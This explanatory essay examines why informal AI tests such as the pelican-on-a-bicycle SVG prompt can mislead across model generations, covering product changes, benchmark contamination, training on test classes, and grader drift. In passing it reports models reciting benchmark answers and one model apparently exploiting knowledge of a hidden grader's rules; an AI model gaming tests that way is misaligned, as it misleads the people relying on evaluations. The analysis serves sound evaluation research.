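The pelican task could change in this way too. If a chat application turns the SVG code into a picture and shows it to the model before the user sees it, the model can correct mistakes such as a floating foot. The prompt is the same, but the model no longer has to draw without seeing the result.

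The user tests a product, which consists of a model and everything the company has put around it, and often it is these additions that have changed rather than the model. The company may have rewritten the system prompt, which is text placed before the user's own. It may have added web search or a place to run code to the harness, or raised or lowered the default amount of reasoning. Willison's grids of pelicans show how much the amount of reasoning can matter.

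Some products also contain a router, a program that selects which model will answer. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router in ChatGPT that sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that the router had not worked for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. People who ran the same task on GPT-5 that day and again a week later could have seen better results only because the router was working again.

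The opposite can also happen. GPT-5's successors did worse than GPT-5 on the car wash question, but they could be more able models whose default settings had moved towards shorter reasoning. Comparing the models at matched settings would help to check this, although "high" effort in one model may not mean the same amount of work as "high" in the next.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

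A well-known dispute in 2023 was about this problem. In July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. One task was to decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many users who had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse took the result as proof.

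Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They had noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any division. When they tested numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On their reading, the models had been guessing in both versions, and only the default guess had changed. They distinguished between a model's capability, which is what it can do, and its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a given prompt.

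They made a similar objection to the code results. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the check treated these marks as part of the program.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on this balanced test fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The new result supports half of the reply. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the June version did about as well as a fixed guess. The March version did much better than that. If it still got about 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the non-primes right, and always saying "prime" would have got all of those wrong.

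The fall therefore shrank from 95 points to 33, which is still large. Chen and colleagues attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to think step by step. The remaining fall may therefore have more to do with whether the model did the working than with whether it could. That distinction mattered a great deal to anyone asking whether GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability, but hardly at all to a developer whose program sent that exact prompt, since the answers had become useless either way.

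Later work has confirmed that single items often move against the general trend. *Beyond the Mean* describes research that found "negative flips", questions that one version of a model answers correctly and the next gets wrong, in several pairs of models. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared neighbouring generations of open chat models on benchmarks of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, the score moved by 8 points on average, and it fell in 47.5% of them. These changes in scores could come from changes in the models' underlying qualities or in how the tests work on them. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that a newer model will do at least as well on any given test.

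### Why one item cannot show its own bias

Narayanan and Kapoor found the fault by adding questions with a different correct answer. The original 500 questions all had the same correct answer, so a change in the model's default guess changed the results on all of them together, and in this respect they were little more informative than a single question.

The factor model shows why extra items are necessary. If the loading stays the same, the change in the average score on a task from an old generation to a new one is

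change in x = change in τ + λ × (change in θ)

The person running the test sees only the left-hand side. If the score rises by 10 points, ability may have risen by 10/λ with the intercept unchanged, the intercept may have risen by 10 with ability unchanged, or both may have changed. Running the task a thousand times will give a more precise estimate of the rise but cannot show how much of it came from each cause.

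Two tasks with known loadings give two equations but three unknowns: the change in ability and the change in each task's intercept. If the gains are out of proportion to the loadings, at least one task has shifted, but an analyst cannot tell which from the gains alone. Psychometricians address this by assuming that certain items, called anchors, have not shifted. Wicherts and Dolan note that if enough invariant measures remain, an analyst can estimate both the change in ability and the size of the bias in the other measures. Someone with only the pelican task would have to use it as its own anchor, and so assume that it has not shifted when that is what they need to find out.

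If a new tool raises each task's score in proportion to the task's loading on ability, a tester cannot distinguish the tool's effect from a rise in ability by analyzing the scores, even with a large set of tasks. The tester would have to look at how the model produced its answers, or switch the tool off.

### What researchers have tested on language models

Sühr and colleagues compared a language model with people on a personality questionnaire, estimating the loadings separately from each set of answers. The loadings did not match, so a model's score for extraversion, say, does not mean what the same score means for a person. They argue that the same applies to intelligence tests and professional exams until someone shows otherwise.

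Evidence about behaviour supports the same conclusion. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. For sexism and racism, the models' scores were negatively correlated with the bias they showed when writing reference letters or recommending neighbourhoods. Reversing the order of the answer options, which makes little difference to people, changed many of the models' answers.

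This might be because the questionnaires were designed for humans, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built one for language models, with statements about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models fell into five stable factors, but scores on these factors had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behavior. Neither study tests invariance, and answering questions about oneself is very different from drawing a pelican. Still, they are a warning that a test can give consistent results on models without measuring what its name suggests.

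The most thorough item-by-item comparison, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), examines translated questions. It uses two benchmarks that exist in several languages: MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, and Global MMLU, which has questions on many academic subjects. About 100 models answered each. To adjust for some languages being harder for models overall, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items in each language whose difficulty ranking moved least. They then checked whether each remaining item was unusually hard or easy compared with its English version. They traced the differences to particular items, not to whole languages. On MGSM, some problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range.

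Dhar and colleagues kept the models the same and changed the wording, which is the reverse of rerunning one prompt on new models. But translation leaves the mathematics of a problem unchanged, and if it can still make some items harder or easier relative to others, it would be surprising if new training methods and tools never did. They also found that discrimination was much less stable than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the items identically, difficulty reached 0.54 on MGSM and discrimination 0.19.

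Comparisons between groups of models are newer. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) called the search for DIF between model families "still nascent". *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) sets out such a test for a safety benchmark with 398 items and 81 models. It sorts the models into bands of similar estimated ability to refuse harmful requests, then checks within each band whether the chance of passing an item still depends on the developer. The test flags an item that is unusually easy for one developer's models compared with others in the same band, so having safer models overall does not trigger it.

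Model families also seem to differ in which questions they do well on. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) plotted models' estimated ability against the average probability they gave to correct answers, and the points formed several bands instead of one line. Most of the models in the upper band were derived from those of the French company Mistral. Two models from different families could therefore have the same average but different estimated abilities, because they did well on different questions.

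Other results are more reassuring. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 122 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic benchmark MMLU. The questions' difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable when the analysis left out each developer's models in turn. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) randomly split 1,000 open-weights models in half and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions separately for each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99.

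That correlation shows that the estimates are precise, but not that they hold across generations. A random split puts old and new models, and members of every family, into both halves, so anything peculiar to one generation affects both halves alike. The thousand models also covered only 50 combinations of family and size. A test of invariance would have to put the older models in one group and the newer ones in the other. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares models from 2023 with models from after June 2024, but the older group answered MMLU questions and the newer group answered MMLU-Pro questions, so the two groups had no items in common.

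No published study appears to have matched models from successive generations on ability and then checked whether each task works the same way in both. Such a study would be hard to do because each generation contains few independent models, with many descended from the same originals. The tasks also can't be too hard for the old models or too easy for the new ones, and few tasks qualify when progress is fast. Researchers would also need a separate set of trusted tasks to match the models on ability.

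Without such a test, Sühr and colleagues argue, nobody can assume invariance between language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on legal texts could raise a model's total score considerably. They say it would be absurd to call this a rise in general intelligence. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and that these rankings have often held up on new versions of a test. But they add that this stability depends on the models being trained on the same data, and companies change the data from one generation to the next.

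### When better tools are real progress

A good objection to this is that people who use AI for work use a product, not a latent ability. If the new version answers correctly because it can run code, they still have a correct answer. An accountant who moves from paper to a spreadsheet has not become better at arithmetic, but the clients get faster and more accurate accounts. That improvement is real, not a measurement error.

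Psychometric theory largely supports this view, since it defines bias relative to what the test is for. Wicherts and Dolan point out that if the aim is to measure only the specific skill that a subtest requires, a group's advantage on that subtest may be a real difference rather than bias. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) similarly advises that when DIF reveals that an item also depends on a second trait, it can be reasonable to keep the item if the test is meant to measure that trait too. If the aim is to find out whether a product can now do a task, skill with tools is clearly part of what the test is meant to measure.

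It is also hard to separate the model from its tools. A model that writes a program to answer the prime-number question, instead of guessing, has learned something that will help with many other questions. Forbidding code in order to test the model alone would hide this improvement.

The objection holds for claims about the product and this task, but it is less useful for predicting results on other tasks. Running code settles whether any number of ordinary size is prime, but it helps much less with a proof about prime numbers in general, so a person who credits the improvement to mathematical ability will expect too much. The jump in scores is also no guide to the size of the next one, because a product can gain code execution only once.

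Measuring the whole product also means counting its failures. If a broken router makes GPT-5 worse for a day, the product is worse that day, however good the model behind it is. The product tested also has to be the one the reader will use. A drawing made in a paid application, where the model could look at its first attempt and correct it, is weak evidence of what a programmer will get by sending the same prompt directly to the model with no tools.

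## Whether the task has leaked into training

Willison wrote in November 2025 that almost every time he shares a new pelican drawing, someone asks how he knows that AI companies aren't training for his test. If they are, a better drawing may come from practice at that task, which would be differential item functioning with a suspected cause. A famous task can become easier in at least four ways without general ability rising to match, and each would leave a different pattern of scores on related tasks.

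### Four ways a famous task becomes easier

A task leaks most directly when it and its answers enter the training data. This can easily happen by accident, because companies collect training text from the web and people post test questions there. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) counts 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, as contaminated by a single large collection of web text.

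A model that has memorised a question does unusually well on it but not much better on others, and can sometimes recite the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model was shown some solved examples and one new problem, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their official solutions and a typing error from the original, "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, while a comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

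Such copies can raise scores considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples instead. But with 1.2 million ordinary examples it reached 61.2%, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model has seen the answers.

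Memorisation is less of a worry for the pelican task, because it has no official answer and most published examples are poor. In *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*, Willison (2026) welcomed a developer's attempt to pollute the training data with mislabelled pictures, such as a bear on a snowboard captioned as a pelican on a bicycle. He added that most of his own examples "count as poisoning too".

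A model can also learn from discussion of a task. Posts about the pelican test describe common mistakes, such as a badly shaped frame or feet that miss the pedals, and a model trained on enough of these posts might avoid the mistakes without copying anyone's drawing. The gain would probably be small and would extend to other drawings where the same advice applies, such as a heron on a bicycle. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a related problem with medical benchmarks. Even if the questions are secret, a model can learn the answers from published case reports if the questions were based on them.

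A company could also train for the task on purpose, for instance by commissioning hundreds of good drawings of pelicans on bicycles, or having a model draw them repeatedly and rewarding the best. The model would then draw pelicans on bicycles unusually well compared with other combinations, which Willison's check with other creatures and vehicles should expose. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI has denied that his company does anything like this: "we do not hill climb on svg art".

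Finally, a company could train on a whole class of tasks, such as drawing animals on vehicles or SVG drawing in general. The pelican would then improve together with the heron and the giraffe, and only a comparison with quite different skills would show that the improvement was unusual. A company can do this without intending to cheat. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many developers try to improve on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit it.

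| What changed | Pelicans on bicycles | Other animals on other vehicles | Unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the training data | Better, and similar to published drawings | Little change | No change |
| Discussion in the training data | Slightly better | Slightly better where the same advice applies | No change |
| Deliberate training on the task | Much better | Little change | No change |
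| Deliberate training on the class | Much better | Much better | Little change |
| General ability | Better | Better | Better |

### Castillo's grid of animals and vehicles

In July 2026, Dylan Castillo published an experiment on his blog that could separate some of these patterns. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's. He gave each prompt three times to seven models, each from a different company: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The 1,008 resulting images cost about $80. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each image from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

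Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. These rankings alone are weak evidence about whether the task leaked into training, as Castillo says, because some things are harder to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. A model trained heavily on pelicans on bicycles might still draw them worse than cats on skateboards.

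To allow for this, Castillo fitted a regression that splits each score into parts:

score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of this animal on this vehicle + the lab's pelican boost + the lab's bicycle boost + the lab's extra boost for the pair + chance

A "lab" here is an AI company, represented by its one model. The pelican boost applies to any picture of a pelican, the bicycle boost to any picture of a bicycle, and the extra boost only to pictures of pelicans on bicycles. All three are relative to the average lab. Suppose one lab beats the average by 0.2 points on most drawings, 0.3 on pelicans with other vehicles, 0.2 on bicycles with other riders, and 0.7 on pelicans on bicycles. Its general level is +0.2, its pelican boost is +0.1 and its bicycle boost is zero. These add up to 0.3, so the remaining 0.4 of its lead on pelicans on bicycles is the extra boost, which is what special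 training would produce.

Castillo found very little sign of leakage. The labs' pelican boosts ranged from −0.11 to +0.14, and none was close to statistical significance. The bicycle boosts ranged from −0.18 for Grok to +0.27 for Gemini. The largest extra boost for the pair was GLM's, at +0.35, but chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 12% of the time (p = 0.12).

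Only Gemini's bicycle boost had a p-value (0.022) below the usual threshold of 0.05. Castillo had run 21 tests, three for each lab, and about one should fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real effects (21 × 0.05 ≈ 1.05). If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 66%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.002, which is far below Gemini's p-value.

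Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised scene. Pelicans on bicycles were the only combination in which all 21 pictures faced right. But 81% of all the animals on bicycles and 78% of all the pelicans also faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. Other combinations had recurring details too, with a sun in every picture of a flamingo on a boat and scarves on 38% of the otters on planes. A commenter called OtherShrezzing had taken the pelicans' uniform style as a sign that companies were buying collections of well-drawn animals on vehicles to train on. Others in the same discussion explained the direction more simply, saying that people usually photograph a bicycle from the side with the chain, which makes it face right.

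Willison called the experiment an "excellent piece of work", far more diligent than his own spot checks, and accepted its result for the models tested.

### What the experiment could have missed

The confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so a real boost of 0.6 would reach significance only about half the time, and a boost would need to be nearly 0.9 to be detected 80% of the time. The experiment is evidence against a large advantage for pelicans on bicycles but provides little evidence either way about a modest one. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only three pelicans on bicycles per lab. If chance affects every combination about equally, adding nine more pelicans on bicycles from each lab, 63 images in all, would have narrowed the intervals for the extra boost by about a third and cost roughly $5.

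The regression also compares labs only with each other. If all seven had practised pelicans on bicycles to the same extent, the pair would look easier for everyone and no lab would show a boost. The pair's low ranking makes this less likely, but nobody knows how low it would have ranked without any practice.

Every score depends on a single judge, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same scores if run again. If the judge often failed to tell a good bicycle from a mediocre one, its scores could hide a real difference. Its connection to OpenAI is less of a problem, because any preference for OpenAI's style would raise the lab's scores on all 48 combinations, and the regression would treat that as part of the lab's general level.

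The largest gap in the experiment, as Castillo says, is that it can't rule out what he calls "SVGmaxxing". If a lab trained its model on SVG drawing in general, or on many animals and vehicles, the model's drawings would improve across the whole grid, and the results would look exactly like those of a better model.

### Training on the whole class

At least one company, Google, has publicly promoted this whole class of drawings. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised the model's improved SVG animation. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described a video from Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, that showed a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle on a skateboard. Castillo says Google openly optimises for SVG. By July, Willison thought Gemini might have been optimised for any animal on any vehicle, though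 he still doubted that labs were training for his specific prompt.

Some readers of Castillo's article objected that training on SVG drawing in general spoils the test just as badly as training on the pelican itself. The pelican was informative because SVG drawing was an unusual task for a language model, and companies had little reason to train for it. A model that drew it well was presumably good at combining what it knew about birds, bicycles and code, and was likely to be good at other things. Once companies train models on SVG drawing, a better pelican is evidence of that training and much weaker evidence of other abilities.

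Willison's own experience fits this. For about the first year, he found a surprising correlation between how well a model drew pelicans and how good it was overall. By July 2026 he thought the connection was "mostly severed", because GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, though he did not think it was as good a model as Fable. One possible reason is training on the whole class of tasks. Another is that the companies with the strongest models stopped caring about SVG.

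Other readers replied that drawing is a useful skill and that getting better at it is hardly cheating. That is a fair defence of the companies, and someone who needs illustrations needn't care how the model learned to make them. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to use the pelican drawings to judge how well a model does research or accounting.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that when a model has been trained on a class of tasks, it can be hard to detect this by testing it on new examples. Their controlled experiment used Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Their main benchmark, MuSR, consists of questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. They split these questions into two halves and trained the model on "semantic duplicates" of one half, which are new questions with the same underlying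 logic but different wording and details.

Accuracy on MuSR rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, rising as much on the half with no duplicates as on the half with them. A tester who checked for contamination by asking new questions of the same type would have found nothing wrong. On TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%. This suggests that the model had learned to do MuSR questions without getting better at detective reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because random guessing on TrueDetective gives about 24%, and a small improvement in reasoning may not show up in scores that close to chance.

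The effect also appeared with a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 of Olmo's training examples were semantic duplicates of a given question in the programming benchmark MBPP. They added MuSR duplicates at that rate to ordinary training data for three models. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR that had not been duplicated than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo, more than half of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Companies' usual filters would not have prevented this, since no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the team found in Olmo's real training data.

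Results differed on other benchmarks. When the model trained on exact copies of half of MBPP, its score rose 17 points on the copied questions and only 2 on the rest, as memorising would predict. Training on semantic duplicates raised its score by 9 points on the duplicated half and 7 on the rest. It also raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, so the model had apparently learned something about programming more generally. On logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped. How much training on some questions helps with others therefore depends on the task, and nobody has measured this for SVG drawing.

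This matters for the pelican test, as a disagreement about one of Alibaba's models shows. In April 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat Claude Opus 4.7 at drawing the pelican, and Willison admitted to "a little glint of suspicion". He tried both models on a prompt he had kept secret, a flamingo on a unicycle. Qwen won again, and he concluded that Alibaba was not cheating. He had also said that he would love to catch a lab whose model drew a great pelican on a bicycle but a terrible sloth on a skateboard. A reader called Topfi gave both models the sloth prompt and found Qwen's sloth barely recognisable and Claude's far better.

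Both results could be right. A flamingo on a unicycle is closer to a pelican on a bicycle than a sloth on a skateboard is, so training on a narrow class could help with the flamingo but not the sloth. But these are a few single drawings, and one comes from a critic who was looking for a failure. Castillo's grid can't resolve this because it includes neither a sloth nor this version of Qwen.

### Fresh matched items

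Makers of formal benchmarks check for contamination by writing new questions to match the old ones. In 2024, for example, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, to match the public benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that does clearly worse on the new set has probably benefited from familiarity with the old one. Zhang and colleagues found such drops in several model families, but little sign of them in the leading models of the time.

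The method depends on the new questions being no harder than the old ones. *VeRA* (2026) tested this with a control. It changed the inputs to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while keeping the computation the same, and gave both versions to sixteen models. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new versions, average accuracy fell by 12.8 points on the 2024 problems and 6.9 points on the 2025 problems. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, it fell by 15.1 and 6.3 points. Familiarity would explain the larger drops on the 2024 problems, which had been in circulation longer. On the control, a similarly hard but much less widely used benchmark, new inputs lowered accuracy by only about one point, which suggests that changing the inputs does not make problems harder in general.

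Results without such a control are harder to interpret. MaxxBench, another benchmark, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the changed tasks than on the originals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 15.8 points lower. Part of each drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. *Test of Time* (2025) warns that comparisons between questions from before and after a model's training depend heavily on how researchers write the questions, even when they use the same source material. It also warns that a model that shows no drop may still be contaminated.

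Another approach is to remove the credit for leaked questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated the four base models' scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. The new scores underestimate ERNIE's ability, because it would surely have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them. But they show that its first place depended on questions it could recite.

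Contamination can grow from one model to the next, which can distort a trend. The same researchers checked whether models mentioned rules that were in a test's hidden grading program but not in their instructions. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that only the hidden test specified. While solving 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules in nine, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. If K3.1 Pro scores higher than K3 on those tasks, some of the gain may come from knowing how the grader works.

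With fresh items, a tester can estimate how much of a gain comes from familiarity:

extra gain on the famous task = (new model − old model on the famous task) − (new model − old model on fresh tasks)

If the new model scores 25 points higher than the old one on the famous task and 15 points higher on fresh tasks that match it, familiarity may account for about 10 of the 25. The tester must run both models on the fresh tasks to make this estimate, and luck in any of the four scores affects it. Angulo and colleagues advise deciding how to change the task before seeing any scores, so that nobody can keep trying new prompts until a model fails. If the company has trained the model on the same type of task as all the fresh ones, the difference between the two gains will be near zero however much that training helped.

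### Private and public tasks

Keeping a task secret prevents people from copying or discussing it and companies from deliberately training for it. But to test a model that runs on a company's computers, a person has to send the company the prompt, and the company may keep it. In November 2025, Willison quoted a statement that mentions a court order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to The New York Times and other plaintiffs, so the company had evidently stored a great many. A company may not train on the prompts it stores, and one prompt among millions would probably have little effect if it did. Running a model on one's own computer, as Willison did with Qwen, avoids the risk entirely.

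Keeping a task secret gives much less protection against training on similar tasks. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination, and a private test set prevents only the direct kind, in which the test items themselves are in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from the ARC benchmarks, which are made up of puzzles on coloured grids. The researchers gave a model a puzzle as numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for, but the model still used the right colours in its reasoning. They took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, and concluded that private puzzles need to differ in kind from the public ones. Similarly, a model may never have seen a secret prompt for a badger on a tricycle but still have practised hundreds of similar drawings.

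The main drawback of a private task is that nobody else can check the result. Topfi, who also keeps private tests, reports that Thinking Machines' model Inkling answered some queries that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. This may be true, but readers can't find out how hard the queries were, how many times each model tried them, or how many others Inkling failed, so they can't correct for luck or selective reporting.

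Anyone with a few dollars can check a public task, and Castillo could run his experiment only because Willison's prompt was well known. He also published his code and data, so others can repeat the analysis with a different judge. But when a task is public, a model with web search can look up the task and good answers to it during the test. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination because it depends on the run, not the training data. A tester can largely prevent it by turning off the search tool.

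Willison gets some of the benefits of both by holding a few prompts back and publishing one when he needs it, though each prompt works only once. Three months after he published his flamingo on a unicycle prompt, the flamingo on a unicycle was one of the 48 combinations in Castillo's grid. An organisation with many tasks, such as METR, can keep some private, publish others and compare the results.

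## How the person who runs and grades the test changes

Even if no company has trained for a task, a series of results can be misleading if the tester's prompting or judgment changes. In an informal series, one person usually writes the prompt, runs it and grades the result, knowing which model produced it. Over two years, that person learns to write better prompts, looks at hundreds of other results and reads about every launch. Both these changes and changes in the models can affect the grades, and a reader can't separate the two effects from the grades alone.

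### Learning to prompt

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the improvement from a new image generator came from the generator and how much from its users. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online, 1,893 of whom met the conditions for the analysis. They randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step that rewrote the participant's prompts. No participant knew which version they had. Each had 25 minutes to recreate one of 15 target pictures by writing at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus of twice the basic fee.

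Since one prompt can produce many different pictures, the team generated ten from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers and gives similar pictures similar lists. People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average (about 0.19 standard deviations) than people using DALL-E 2 and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

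To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues reran both groups' prompts on both models. The scores below are relative to those from the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Users of DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Users of DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Moving the old prompts to the new model produced 51% of the total gain, and the rest came from the different prompts that people wrote once they had the new model. A tester who kept the old prompts would have missed the second part and underrated DALL-E 3. Running the new prompts on both models would have shown a gap of about 0.0144, close to the full improvement. A fixed prompt holds the tester's skill constant, but how much progress it shows depends on which model it was written for.

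The team's simplified theory makes the tester's difficulty plain. It gives the quality of a result as

quality = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort put into the prompt. With θ = 0.4, s = 0.5 and x = 4, quality is 0.55. Raising skill to 0.75 lifts it to 0.70, and so does raising the model's capacity to 0.6 instead. Someone who sees only the results can't tell a better model from a better user. The experiment also shows where the theory is too simple. In the formula, better prompts help every model, but the prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no significant gain on DALL-E 2. The users had apparently learned what this particular model could do with extra detail, which is more specific than becoming good at prompting.

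In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which was the default in OpenAI's interface for programmers. GPT-4 often added unrequested details, and the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of having DALL-E 3. A tester who used that interface to compare the two models on the same prompt would therefore have been giving DALL-E 3 a different one.

Willison's pelican prompt is nine words long and leaves nearly everything to the model, so it isn't tuned to any particular one. But it also can't show whether a newer model would make better use of a paragraph about bicycle frame geometry. Mollick changed his otter prompt for newer kinds of model, which reveals more of what they can do but means the results no longer form a comparable series.

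The even split between model and prompts may not hold elsewhere. The experiment tested only one upgrade, from one image model to another, and the estimate of the prompts' share is imprecise (p = 0.024). The upgrade also helped weaker participants more than stronger ones, so a beginner and an expert who test the same two models may see different amounts of progress.

### How graders drift

A grader can become harsher or more lenient even when the written standard stays the same. To measure this, researchers need graders to mark identical work at different times. Yeates, Moult and colleagues did this in a practical exam for medical students at Keele University in the UK (*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, 2022). Between marking live students, examiners marked videos of other students' performances. Some examiners saw a given video among their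 first eight performances, and others saw it later.

The videos averaged 19.9 on a scale from 6 to 27 when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late. The drop of 1.3 points is 6.2% of the scale, or 0.35 standard deviations. The effect is small, but almost a quarter of the exam performances were close enough to the pass mark for a change of that size to alter the result. Yeates and colleagues say the evidence is somewhat tentative because marks for the whole exam showed no significant drift.

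A tester also can't correct for drift by subtracting a standard amount. Yeates and colleagues describe one earlier exam in which marks rose by 8.8% between the first and last stations, and another in which they fell by about 3% between the first and last groups of students. Neither study could rule out a change in the students as the cause.

These exams took hours or days, whereas an informal series takes years. Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*, followed 167 raters for 12 months after they trained to score videotaped interviews with depressed patients. Their agreement with experts fell from 99.3% to 87%. Agreement among the raters fell only slightly, from 0.752 to 0.730 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only some of them had drifted. This conference abstract from a company, ProPhase, doesn't report whether scores drifted up or down, but it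 shows that even trained raters using a standard scale can drift from it within a year.

Large testing programmes can keep the effect of grader drift small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes drift that changed students' final scores by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common way to monitor graders, in which organisers mix answers that experts have already scored into a grader's work and retrain or dismiss graders who disagree with the experts too often. A person grading pelican drawings at home has no such check, and no colleagues whose errors might cancel out their own.

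Graders may also compare each piece of work with the one before. In a contrast effect, a mediocre answer gets a higher mark after a terrible one than after a brilliant one. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, examiners tend to judge candidates against each other without realising it. Yeates and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with typical contrast effects of about 0.6 standard deviations, but found no such effect in their own exam. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports evidence of the reverse, called assimilation, in which a grader's mark moves towards the previous one.

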